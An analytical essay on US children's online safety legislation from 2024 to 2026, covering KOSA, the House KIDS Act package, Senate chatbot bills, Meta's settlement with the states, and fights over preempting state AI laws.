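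Instead of a duty of care, the KIDS Act requires platforms to have and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. The list omits depression, suicide and eating disorders. An industry source told Roll Call that companies are more familiar with this standard than with a duty of care. Both versions depend on what is reasonable, so the larger difference is in what a court would examine. Under the Senate bill, it would examine how the company designed its product, and under the House bill, whether the company had adequate policies and followed them.

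The chatbot provisions came from two smaller bills. The SAFE BOTs Act would require companies to tell minors that they are talking to an AI system, direct them to crisis services if they mention suicide, and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. It would also bar chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, such as therapists. The AWARE Act would have the FTC publish advice on chatbots for parents, teachers and children.

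These rules are mild compared with the GUARD Act, a separate Senate bill from Blumenthal and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley that would ban companion chatbots for minors and make chatbot companies verify users' ages. The bill was still pending in August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Age checks divided technology companies as well as legislators. The App Store Accountability Act would make app stores verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The Verge's *House lawmakers online safety bills kids act* reports that Meta and Spotify want app stores to do this, while Apple and Google are lobbying against it. Adding more bills to a package therefore also brings in more of these commercial disputes.

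The March version of the KIDS Act would also have barred states from setting stricter rules. More than 40 state attorneys general from both parties objected that this would protect large technology companies from oversight, Feiner reported. In December 2025, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group critical of large technology companies, had already accused House Republicans of using a weak KOSA to win a permanent ban on state AI laws.

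The committee approved the KIDS Act by 28 votes to 24 on 5 March, the day the Senate passed COPPA 2.0. The package combined 12 children's bills, but every Democrat on the committee voted against it. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said the bills would leave children "less safe online than they are today". Guthrie replied that the two parties had negotiated for months and that the lack of consensus was no excuse for inaction, according to The Washington Times (2026).

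### How a party-line bill won two-thirds of the House

Guthrie could not pass the bill with Republican votes alone. Republicans could lose only one of their members on a party-line vote, and more than one disliked the bill, The Washington Times noted. This gave Pallone a strong position, and on 22 June he and Guthrie announced a compromise.

The most important change turned the preemption clause from a ceiling on state protections into a floor. Pallone told the House that states could even impose a duty of care. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group that still had constitutional objections to the bill, called the new clause "appropriately narrow". Democrats also won privacy protections for teenagers, based on COPPA 2.0, and a federal registry of data brokers, the companies that buy and sell personal information. Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids'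 Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026) reports that the revised bill drew on 14 earlier proposals.

Guthrie and Pallone made further changes on Friday 26 June. They removed a clause that let platforms consider technical feasibility when setting their policies. They also removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent and a statement that the bill did not require companies to weaken security tools such as encryption. The House voted the following Monday.

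House leaders brought the bill up under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate, allows no floor amendments and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. With 384 members voting, the bill needed 256 votes and got 267. It would have failed if 12 supporters had voted no.

House Democrats had reasons to accept the deal beyond its provisions. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* notes that it omitted the preemption of state AI laws that Silicon Valley wanted. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called it "a good first step" and added, "It's not how I would write the bill. But we're not in the majority". The Democrats' choice resembled the one in Gilbert's example. Republican leaders could keep the Senate's KOSA off the House floor, as they had in 2024, so Democrats who rejected the compromise had little chance of a vote on something better.

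The package helped here because it gave the negotiators more to trade than KOSA alone would have. Republicans kept the duty of care out, and Democrats got privacy rules and freedom for the states. But the concessions seem to have mattered much more than the number of bills, since the 12-bill version had failed to attract Democrats in March.

The speed of the vote was controversial. In Techdirt's *The KIDS Act Would Require Age Checks To Get Online* (2026), Joe Mullin of the EFF complained that legislators were moving many proposals at once without debating their merits. He also argued that the bills set different age rules for different services, and that companies would respond by checking everyone's age. This second problem is a real drawback of combining bills that different people wrote at different times, and a slower process might have fixed some of it.

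### Why KOSA's sponsors opposed the package

On the day the House passed its bill, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" in a statement released by Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026). Blackburn had already made the duty of care a condition of any deal, and Blumenthal said the House version was "dead in the Senate".

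Many of the families who had campaigned for KOSA agreed with the senators. Shapero and Nazzaro reported on a letter in which more than 500 parents said they would never have supported KOSA if they had known what the House would do to it. But the children's coalition had split, and 15 children's and medical groups wrote to the House committee in support of the revised package.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued that the House bill would help social media companies get lawsuits over the design of their products thrown out. Families and states were bringing such suits and had recently won cases in New Mexico and California. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, also said the bill would shield the companies.

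Pallone replied that the bill set only a floor. I think this addresses concerns about state statutes better than concerns about lawsuits. A company that had adopted the federal "reasonable policies" could tell a jury that it had done what Congress considered reasonable, even if the federal law did not formally block the case. It is uncertain how well that defence would work, but the possibility explains why senators who did not object to the floor could still consider the bill worse than no bill at all.

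Blumenthal feared that lobbyists would exploit confusion between two bills that both contained provisions called KOSA. Once Congress had passed a law with that name, it might not return to the duty of care for years. Meanwhile, Blackburn was discussing a different deal over KOSA with the White House.

Zach Lilly of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, called the amended House bill "a real effort to improve upon" the Senate's approach, although he thought both violated the First Amendment. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, opposed the House bill on similar grounds. Dropping the duty of care therefore lost the bill its original sponsors without satisfying those who had objected to the duty as censorship.

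### The Senate votes bill by bill

On 5 August 2026, Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee instead voted on five children's bills separately, and approved four of them by voice vote. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* describes what each bill would do.

KOSA kept its duty of care. Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, described the committee's vote as unanimous. Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, proposed an amendment requiring platforms to report how much public-service advertising on mental health they carry. He withdrew it because the committee's leaders wanted a clean bill, and he hoped to see it in a broader package later.

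Cruz's CHATBOT Act went further than the House provisions. It would require a parent's consent before a minor could open a chatbot account, and would create family accounts that let parents oversee their children's use. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts. They would also have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the minor had a family account, notify the parents.

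The Youth AI Privacy Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot can keep information from their conversations. Cruz thought parents should be able to choose a longer period, since memory can help with tasks such as learning a language. Cantwell considered unlimited memory a risk to children. The fourth bill would order a study of AI toys. Because the committee was handling these bills separately, the disagreement over chatbot memory affected only Markey's bill and did not delay KOSA.

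The committee split along party lines on the SCREEN Act, which would make pornography sites verify ages, with 15 Republicans voting for it and 13 Democrats against. Too few members were present in person for the result to count, so the committee needed to vote again. Cruz told members that a very similar bill had passed the House with support from both parties, presumably as part of the KIDS Act. If so, this is the clearest sign that the House package included a divisive measure. Senate Democrats could reject the age checks without voting against the rest of the children's agenda, which House Democrats could not do on 29 June.

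Separate votes have a drawback for anyone who wants general AI rules. The Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven other organisations complained that the Senate bills did nothing about transparency, discrimination or personal data for users of all ages. None of the five bills included a wider AI measure, so their easy progress is little evidence of how such a measure would do.

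### Whether packaging helped

Three measures moved through Congress both in packages and separately.

| Measure | In a package | Separately |
|---|---|---|
| KOSA with a duty of care | Passed the Senate 91–3 in 2024, then died in the House | Approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| COPPA 2.0 | Passed the Senate with KOSA in 2024; the House passed a version in the KIDS Act in 2026 | Passed the Senate unanimously in March 2026, then stalled in the House |
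| Chatbot rules for minors | Passed the House in the KIDS Act | Stricter rules approved by a Senate committee in August 2026 |

Nothing in the table became law, either as a standalone bill or as part of a package. KOSA and COPPA 2.0 were popular in the Senate in both forms, but the House would not accept the Senate's text in either. Which chamber was considering the bills predicts the result better than whether they were bundled.

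The comparison also makes the separate bills look a little more successful than they were. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* reports that Cruz had said in June that the session was for legislation that "has a real chance of passing into law". Bills chosen for their good prospects were likely to do well. Passing a committee is also much easier than passing the full House.

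Even so, I think the House package mostly moved the dispute to the Senate. In March the parties disagreed about both preemption and the duty of care. The June deal settled preemption in the House by conceding the point to the Democrats, but left the duty of care for the Senate to resolve. The package helped assemble a House majority and probably helped get pornography age checks through. It did not bring the two chambers closer on the duty of care, the one clause both sides considered essential, and adding more children's bills could not have done so either.

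### Meta's settlement with the states

A trial of claims that Facebook and Instagram harmed children opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. On 26 August, three weeks after the Senate committee's votes, 52 attorneys general from states and territories announced a settlement with Meta, which owns both services and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement gave state governments some of what Congress had been debating since 2022.

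*August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the terms of Meta's deal, which still needed court approval. Meta would pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent changed the settings. Meta would also verify ages, pause notifications at night and during school hours, and let users switch off algorithmic feeds. An outside auditor would check compliance annually for five years.

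Several of these terms resemble KOSA's safeguards, and the fixed hours are stricter than anything in the bill, but the terms apply only to Meta. About $5.3 billion of the payment, along with tighter usage limits, depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting comparable restrictions and paying the states a matching sum. Meta publicly called on them to join. It now has a commercial reason to want its rivals under similar rules. A federal law could impose those rules, although that doesn't mean Meta would accept a duty of care.

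The settlement made preemption matter more. State officials could point to a concrete result of their power to sue, and in the same month a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and redesign parts of its services for minors. Meta said it would appeal. Legislators concerned mainly with children had less reason than in June to accept a weak federal law that might hinder such lawsuits, because having no federal law had become less bad. The settlement could also reduce the pressure to act, since opponents can now say that the states are dealing with the problem. Campaigners did not accept that argument, and Hagen (2026), in *After settlement, CT mom pushes Congress to take up online safety*, found them still calling for KOSA's quick passage in October.

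### The end of the session

The full Senate does not appear to have voted on either KOSA or the KIDS Act by early December 2026. In the last weeks of the session, supporters of online safety laws hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass them. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported on 17 November that a proposed amendment to the Senate's version contained a bill by Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, which i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2026) identifies as the STOP CSAM Act. The bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse.

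The choice of the STOP CSAM Act fits Krutz's finding that leaders tend to keep prominent measures out of omnibus bills. The act is narrower and less well known than KOSA, and it avoids the argument over a general duty of care. It may still fail, because the House and Senate have to agree on a final defence bill.

Any children's bill that does not pass by early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate. With that majority, they will still need some Republican votes to end debate on most bills. KOSA will also lose its main Republican sponsor, because Tennessee elected Blackburn governor. Cantwell and Pallone, who would normally become chairs of the two committees that handle these bills, were on opposite sides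 over the KIDS Act in June.

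## The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and its child-safety exemption

In May 2025, House Republican leaders tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years by putting a moratorium in the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium addressed child safety only through exemptions, which its sponsors rewrote several times to win over wavering Republicans. A year later, the House agreed to let states keep stricter rules for children.

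Supporters wanted to spare companies from following different rules in every state. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules (Brown and O'Brien, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, 2025). Supporters also argued that differing state laws made it harder to compete with China. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

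### The House and Senate versions

The House text barred states and cities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Under the definition in the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), automated decision systems included software that produces "a score, classification, or recommendation" to influence or replace human decisions. The systems that choose what a teenager sees on Instagram arguably fit that description, so the moratorium could also have suspended social media laws.

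Before the floor vote, House Republicans exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty from the moratorium. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were important for enforcing laws against child sexual abuse material.

This exemption was easy to apply, because anyone can look up whether a law carries a criminal penalty. But it left out much of what states were doing for children. Cantwell explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that a state could still prosecute someone for spreading sexual deepfakes, but the person shown in them could lose the right to sue. California could not have enforced its law requiring social media platforms to accept reports of such images and remove the images. The Markup (2025) reported that the moratorium would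 have blocked more than 20 California laws signed in the previous year.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium from the bill, but the House Rules Committee defeated the attempt. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Any Republican who disliked the moratorium had to weigh their objection against defeating the president's main bill.

Senate rules bar reconciliation provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee's chair, tied the moratorium to federal money. Under his text of 5 June, states that regulated AI would lose broadband subsidies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) noted that this version also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. A state that took the money might then have been unable to enforce a criminal law aimed specifically at AI-generated abuse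 images, although a law against all abuse images, however they were made, could still have been enforceable as a general law.

On 25 June Cruz's committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and added $500 million in funding. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the changes satisfied the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules. The committee insisted that only states that chose to take some of the new money would have to pause their laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* reported.

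Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the condition applied to the entire $42.45 billion broadband programme. The government had already allocated that money to the states, but none of it had reached the companies that would build the networks. On Cantwell's reading, Utah would have had to stop enforcing its law on disclosing AI use to customers or risk losing $317 million.

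Cruz also said, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, that the programme would not affect a state's existing "tech-neutral laws", such as those on consumer protection. This assurance offered little protection to many children's laws, because rules about chatbots or recommendation algorithms target specific technologies.

### The compromise, line by line

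Blackburn had opposed the moratorium since the Senate debate began. She was KOSA's main Republican sponsor and represented Tennessee, where the country music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, a law against copying artists' voices without their consent. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise. She welcomed it as a way to "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

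The exemption was one long clause, which Cantwell quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The table first shows the change in the moratorium's length, then breaks the clause into parts.

| Term or wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Five years instead of ten | Halves the time for which participating states must suspend their laws |
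| "A generally applicable law or regulation" | Starts from laws that cover AI along with other things |
| "such as" laws on deceptive practices, "child online safety", "child sexual abuse material", and a person's name, image, voice or likeness | Gives these as examples of general laws, without exempting every law on the subject |
| "or a body of common law" | Adds law made by judges, such as the negligence rules that parents use to sue companies |
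| "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI models and systems | Withdraws the exemption from a law that weighs too heavily on AI |
| "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law | Seems to allow a burden on AI only as far as the law's general aim requires |

The main problem was the burden condition, under which a state law qualified for the exemption only if its burden on AI was not disproportionate. On the evening the text came out, Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, applied this condition to the ELVIS Act, which gives people rights over their voice, real or simulated. The compromise names voice and likeness, but Arnold and Bullock thought AI companies would bear nearly all of the act's burden. They concluded that the pause would probably have applied to the act, which Blackburn wanted to protect.

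One could also read the condition as applying only to common law, the last item before it. Arnold and Bullock rejected this reading because of a comma, and because judge-made law is so general that it is unlikely to burden AI disproportionately. Tennessee could also have argued that a human impersonator can violate the ELVIS Act, so the act isn't only about AI. But it might have had to win that argument in court, since Arnold and Bullock expected that companies could sue to stop a state enforcing its law.

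A children's chatbot law would have been harder to defend because its whole burden would fall on AI. Cantwell's examples included a New York proposal to make chatbot companies provide suicide hotline details when self-harm comes up, a rule that only those companies could break.

Without the condition, a state could have escaped the pause by labelling almost any AI law "child online safety". Cruz needed the exemption to be narrow enough to preserve some of the moratorium, but children's groups needed it to cover laws written specifically for AI. It is hard to think of wording that would have satisfied both.

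Cantwell also warned that technology companies would use the burden condition against existing lawsuits, including one in which dozens of state attorneys general accused Meta of addicting teenagers. Meta settled those claims with the states fourteen months later. Nobody can know whether the condition would have weakened the states' case, but the size of the settlement shows how much they could have lost if it had.

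### Why Blackburn withdrew

On 28 June, the day before the deal, Blackburn shared a letter from more than 140 organisations opposing the ten-year moratorium and added, "We must stand with them", according to Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign. This put her in an awkward position when some of the same groups led the opposition to her compromise.

On 30 June more than 130 organisations urged Senate leaders to remove the revised moratorium too. The signatories ranged from Greenpeace USA and the NAACP, a civil rights group, to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes their central argument, that states wrote many of the laws to deal with problems caused by algorithms and AI, so the laws "burden AI systems by design" and would fall outside the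 exemption. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained separately that the senators had written the new language "without our input".

The compromise also had critics on the populist right. Prominent Trump allies Steve Bannon and Mike Davis spoke of a "semi-truck sized" loophole, a remark the Senate Commerce Committee also circulated. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal and pointed to the concessions Blackburn had won, but support from a free-market think tank could not show worried parents that their states' laws were safe.

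*US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) reports that Blackburn abandoned the compromise less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement quoted in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a framework for online privacy, but she did not reject preemption in principle.

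Cruz said that the agreement "protected kids" and that Trump had called it "terrific", but that "outside interests" had opposed it. He blamed China, California's Democratic governor and transgender groups, among others, but did not mention the many Republican state officials who also opposed the moratorium.

### Explaining the 99–1 vote

On Monday night, Blackburn and Cantwell introduced an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, and Cruz withdrew the compromise (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). Cruz voted for the amendment, and the only vote against it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill.

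Far fewer senators disliked the moratorium than the margin suggests. Cruz, who wrote the Senate version, said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, had reason to dispute this, but he too said that hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

Blackburn's vote mattered so much partly because Republicans held 53 Senate seats and the Democratic side held 47. Andrews counted four Republicans, including Blackburn, who had openly opposed the moratorium since the start of the Senate debate. If those four had voted with the entire Democratic side, they could have struck it by 51 votes to 49. Without Blackburn, the vote would have been tied at 50, and the moratorium would have stayed in the bill. Cruz might have needed more than her vote, though, because other Republicans may have had private doubts.

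Concern about child safety best explains why the compromise collapsed. Children's groups led the opposition to the new wording, and Blackburn cited their objections as her reason for abandoning it. Bereaved parents had also been lobbying the Senate. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

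Child safety is hard to separate from creators' interests here, because the burden condition threatened Tennessee's ELVIS Act in the same way as the children's laws. Blackburn named "kids, creators, and conservatives" together in her statement, and on the Senate floor she praised the states for protecting both children and entertainers. A Tennessee senator might have found the compromise hard to defend even if it had fully covered every children's law.

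But resistance was already large before anyone wrote the compromise, and much of it was about states' rights. In early June, 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators and one independent signed a letter against the moratorium. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Arkansas governor who led the Republican governors' campaign, credited Blackburn with "leading the charge" for the states. An exemption for children could not satisfy officials who objected to losing their authority over AI in general. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators wanted to keep their own states' AI laws or worried about the broadband grants.

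The majority was so large mostly because of the budget bill. Republican leaders wanted to pass the bill by 4 July, and it passed the Senate only 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. It then had to return to the House, where some members, including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, said they would oppose a final bill that contained the AI provision. Once the compromise had collapsed, a Republican who voted to keep the moratorium would have defied many of the party's governors and endangered the president's main bill for a provision that was about to lose anyway.

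If children's groups had accepted the compromise, some form of the moratorium might well have passed the Senate, but those groups alone could not have produced the 99–1 vote.

### The defence bill

Supporters tried again to pass the moratorium in November 2025, this time by attaching it to the annual defence bill, and Trump endorsed the idea. In a letter, Senator Ed Markey's office urged Senate Democrats to oppose the entire defence bill if it included the moratorium. Markey had more leverage than opponents had in the summer because the defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes to end debate.

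Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a protest letter from more than 250 organisations, which warned that Americans would be unable to hold AI companies accountable for algorithms that harmed anyone, including children. Markey also cited the 99–1 vote as proof that the Senate had overwhelmingly rejected the policy. He overstated the original opposition, but senators who had voted to strike the moratorium in July would have had to explain why they now supported it.

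In December Republican leaders left the moratorium out of the final defence bill. The moratorium had become so prominent that its opponents could threaten the bill's passage, even though the bill was must-pass.

### The executive order

Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. The order could not repeal those laws, because it only directs federal officials. In Section 8, Trump told two White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

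Section 8(b) contains the child-safety exemption. Under it, the advisers' recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections, data centres, state governments' own use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined" (Federal Register, 2025).

The exemption has little legal force. It limits what the two advisers may recommend, but Congress can still preempt children's laws, and the president can change the instruction at any time. Under Section 9(c), the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity", so a state couldn't use it to sue advisers who ignored the exemption. The words "otherwise lawful" weaken the exemption further, since the administration could argue that a particular children's law was unconstitutional and therefore not covered.

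The exemption also applies only to the proposed legislation. Section 3 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under section 4, the commerce secretary would identify "onerous" state laws, and under section 5, states with those laws would lose access to some broadband money. None of these sections exempts child-safety laws.

In *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, drew attention to this gap and warned that the federal government could sue a state over a child-safety law or withhold funds because of it. The government would still have to persuade a court that the law was invalid, but the threat alone might discourage a state legislature. The group also complained that the commerce secretary had to consult the president's AI advisers but not child-safety advocates.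 Common Sense Media had made a similar complaint about the summer compromise.

The exemption still had some political value, because it gave states a public commitment to cite. The White House's 2026 draft framework for federal legislation also called for protections for children. Despite that commitment, the White House opposed a Utah bill in early 2026 that combined child protection with wider AI rules.

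### What an exemption can buy

An exemption is a weaker inducement than a children's bill because even a perfect one only preserves what states already have. Suppose a senator cares only about the deal's effect on a state children's law, which is worth 4 to her. Compared with the status quo, a moratorium with a perfect exemption is worth 0. If there is a one in four chance that courts will suspend the law despite the exemption, the deal is worth −1. Better wording can bring that value closer to 0, but it can't give her a reason to vote for the deal.

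The exemption is more likely to persuade a senator who likes the moratorium but worries about children. If the moratorium is worth 2 to him, he gains 1 from the same deal. He will refuse only if he thinks there is more than a 50% chance of losing the children's law. Cruz's compromise could win over such senators if they trusted the wording.

Few senators could assess that wording during an all-night session, so many would have relied on groups they trusted. This gave children's organisations considerable power over the child-safety exemption. Cruz and Blackburn might have kept some of those groups neutral by consulting them first, or by using a test as easy to check as the House's exemption for criminal penalties. Instead, they introduced an unfamiliar legal standard on a Sunday night and needed the votes by Tuesday morning.

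The moratorium's sponsors would have had to offer something new to win over people who saw no benefit in it. Blackburn had already named KOSA and a federal privacy law, and in 2026 the White House began negotiating over KOSA.

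## The 2026 offer to trade children's bills for limits on state AI law

In 2026 the White House offered children's groups new federal protections instead of just an exemption. If Congress overrode some state AI laws, the White House would back KOSA and other bills that Marsha Blackburn had wanted for years. The offer came from two documents that appeared within two days of each other in March.

### The two March texts

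Blackburn's discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, came first, on 18 March. A discussion draft is a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* put its length at nearly 300 pages. The draft contained the Senate's version of KOSA, including the duty of care, and the NO FAKES Act, sponsored by the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons. NO FAKES would let people license digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would forbid transmitting them without consent.

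The draft went well beyond children and musicians. It included the GUARD Act's ban on companion chatbots for minors, a duty of care for chatbot developers, new rights to sue over harmful AI products, audits for political bias and quarterly reports on layoffs caused by AI. After two years, it would have ended Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Senate committees had not yet worked on most of these proposals in that Congress. According to Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, thought the draft tried to please both the president and people worried about AI's harms, and so did little about the harms.

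Blackburn said the president had asked her to "take a shot at drafting this" as a starting point. The White House did not endorse her draft, and on 20 March it published its own three-page legislative framework. According to Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, the framework would not allow states to regulate the development of AI models, penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of a model, or "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it.

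For children, the framework recommended parental controls, age checks that could be as simple as a parent's declaration, and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. It also warned Congress against "open-ended liability" and "ambiguous standards about permissible content". Critics of KOSA had been making much the same complaint about its duty of care, the clause Blackburn cared about most, so the framework was hard to reconcile with her text on that point. NetChoice soon quoted the framework's warning against an AI bill in Tennessee.

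### What each text would have left to the states

Both texts preserved "generally applicable" state laws, a phrase that had already caused trouble in the 2025 compromise. Kraus points out that lawyers sometimes use it only for laws that do not single out one target. Under that reading, a state might lose a law written specifically for children's chatbots. The framework's promise to respect "particular laws to protect children" would then protect much less than it seems to, and would fall short of the president's December 2025 executive order, which directed his advisers not to propose overriding state AI laws on child safety.

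Blackburn's draft avoided this problem for children by separately preserving any state law that protected minors more strongly than the bill did. For adults, it relied on the disputed phrase. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, told Duball that the general preemption clause would probably leave state rules on AI bias and automated decisions in force. That is right only if a law aimed at AI can count as generally applicable, which Kraus doubts is true under the White House text.

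| State law | White House framework | Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on child abuse images, however made | Survives | Survives |
| Chatbot rules for children, stricter than the federal ones | Could fall, as a law aimed at AI | Survives |
| Safety plans for companies developing the most capable models | Probably falls | Depends on the meaning of "generally applicable" |
| Extra duties for businesses that use AI in hiring | Probably falls | Survives, on Leong's reading |

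Blackburn promised "one federal rulebook", but on Leong's reading her draft would have overridden little state law. That limited reach made it easier for children's groups to accept but less useful to a White House that wanted to stop states from regulating AI developers. Any deal with the White House would have to widen the preemption, shorten the list of federal duties, or both.

### The June deal

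By early June, Blackburn and the White House were negotiating over a shorter list. Her office said the package would contain KOSA, the NO FAKES Act "and age verification requirements" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Two people familiar with the talks said it also included the App Store Accountability Act (Mitchell, 2026, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*). That act was presumably the source of the age verification requirements. The package left out the GUARD Act, which children's groups were pressing to add.

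The White House side included Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office; Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council; and aides to the chief of staff and the first lady. In the second week of June, they briefed four groups that campaign on child safety or sexual violence, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The administration held separate talks with companies, reportedly Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

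Blackburn stood to gain help with House Republicans, which she could not get in the Senate. Their leaders had refused KOSA a floor vote in 2024. She was also running for governor of Tennessee against another Republican member of Congress, and Trump had not endorsed either of them. The White House would get the limits on state AI law that it had twice failed to pass. A conservative leader who had doubts about the deal told Mitchell that it was also the White House's "last shot" at winning over some of the populists angry about AI.

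The administration never fully committed to its half of the trade. Blackburn thanked it for having "signaled its support for the duty of care", but an official said the White House had no position on the proposals discussed at the briefing. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that White House staff were also divided over how many state laws to override.

### How subject-matter preemption would work

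Blackburn's office described the deal as subject-matter preemption. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* explains that the package would displace only state AI laws that cover the same areas as the federal bills. A state law in those areas could be displaced even if a company could obey both it and the federal law, so the clause would prevent states from setting stricter rules there.

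The offer's effect on state law depends largely on how broadly "subject" is defined. The table applies two definitions to five kinds of state law. It assumes that the package consists of KOSA, the App Store Accountability Act and NO FAKES, and that no other clause protects the state laws.

| State law | Subject defined as what the three bills regulate | Subject defined as children's online safety and digital replicas |
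|---|---|---|
| Age checks in app stores, as in Texas | Falls | Falls |
| Limits on copying a singer's voice, as in Tennessee | Falls | Falls |
| Ban on companion chatbots for minors | Survives | Falls |
| Rules against AI discrimination in hiring | Survives | Survives |
| Safety plans for developers of frontier models, as in California | Survives | Survives |

Both definitions would preempt state laws about children and performers but leave in force the laws that most concern AI developers. The AI industry gains less from narrower preemption. To preempt California's rules on safety plans, the package would also need federal rules for model developers. It may have included some, since Stan described a requirement that certain developers address risks before releasing a model.

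The White House seems to have considered the wider definition. People familiar with the June briefing told Mitchell that officials presented five points, two of them about preemption. Those two points covered state laws that conflicted with the federal bills, as well as state social media rules on age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act. Under this proposal, Congress would have blocked state bans on companion chatbots without passing one itself.

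Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies told Mitchell that preemption should extend only as far as the federal protections in the same bill. This is a sensible test, and a package that overrode the state GUARD Acts would have failed it. The Senate's KOSA includes a clause that lets states go further. Keeping that clause would have addressed much of the objection but removed most of the preemption that the wider definition provided.

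### Two disputed details

Press accounts differ on whether the deal had a time limit. Stan wrote that it would block state AI laws for three years. Zweifel-Keegan and Mitchell both describe the deal in some detail but mention no limit. Biometric Update covered the deal and a separate House proposal in the same article, and gave a three-year limit only for the House proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published that proposal as a draft on 4 June, days before news of the deal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) confirms its three-year limit.

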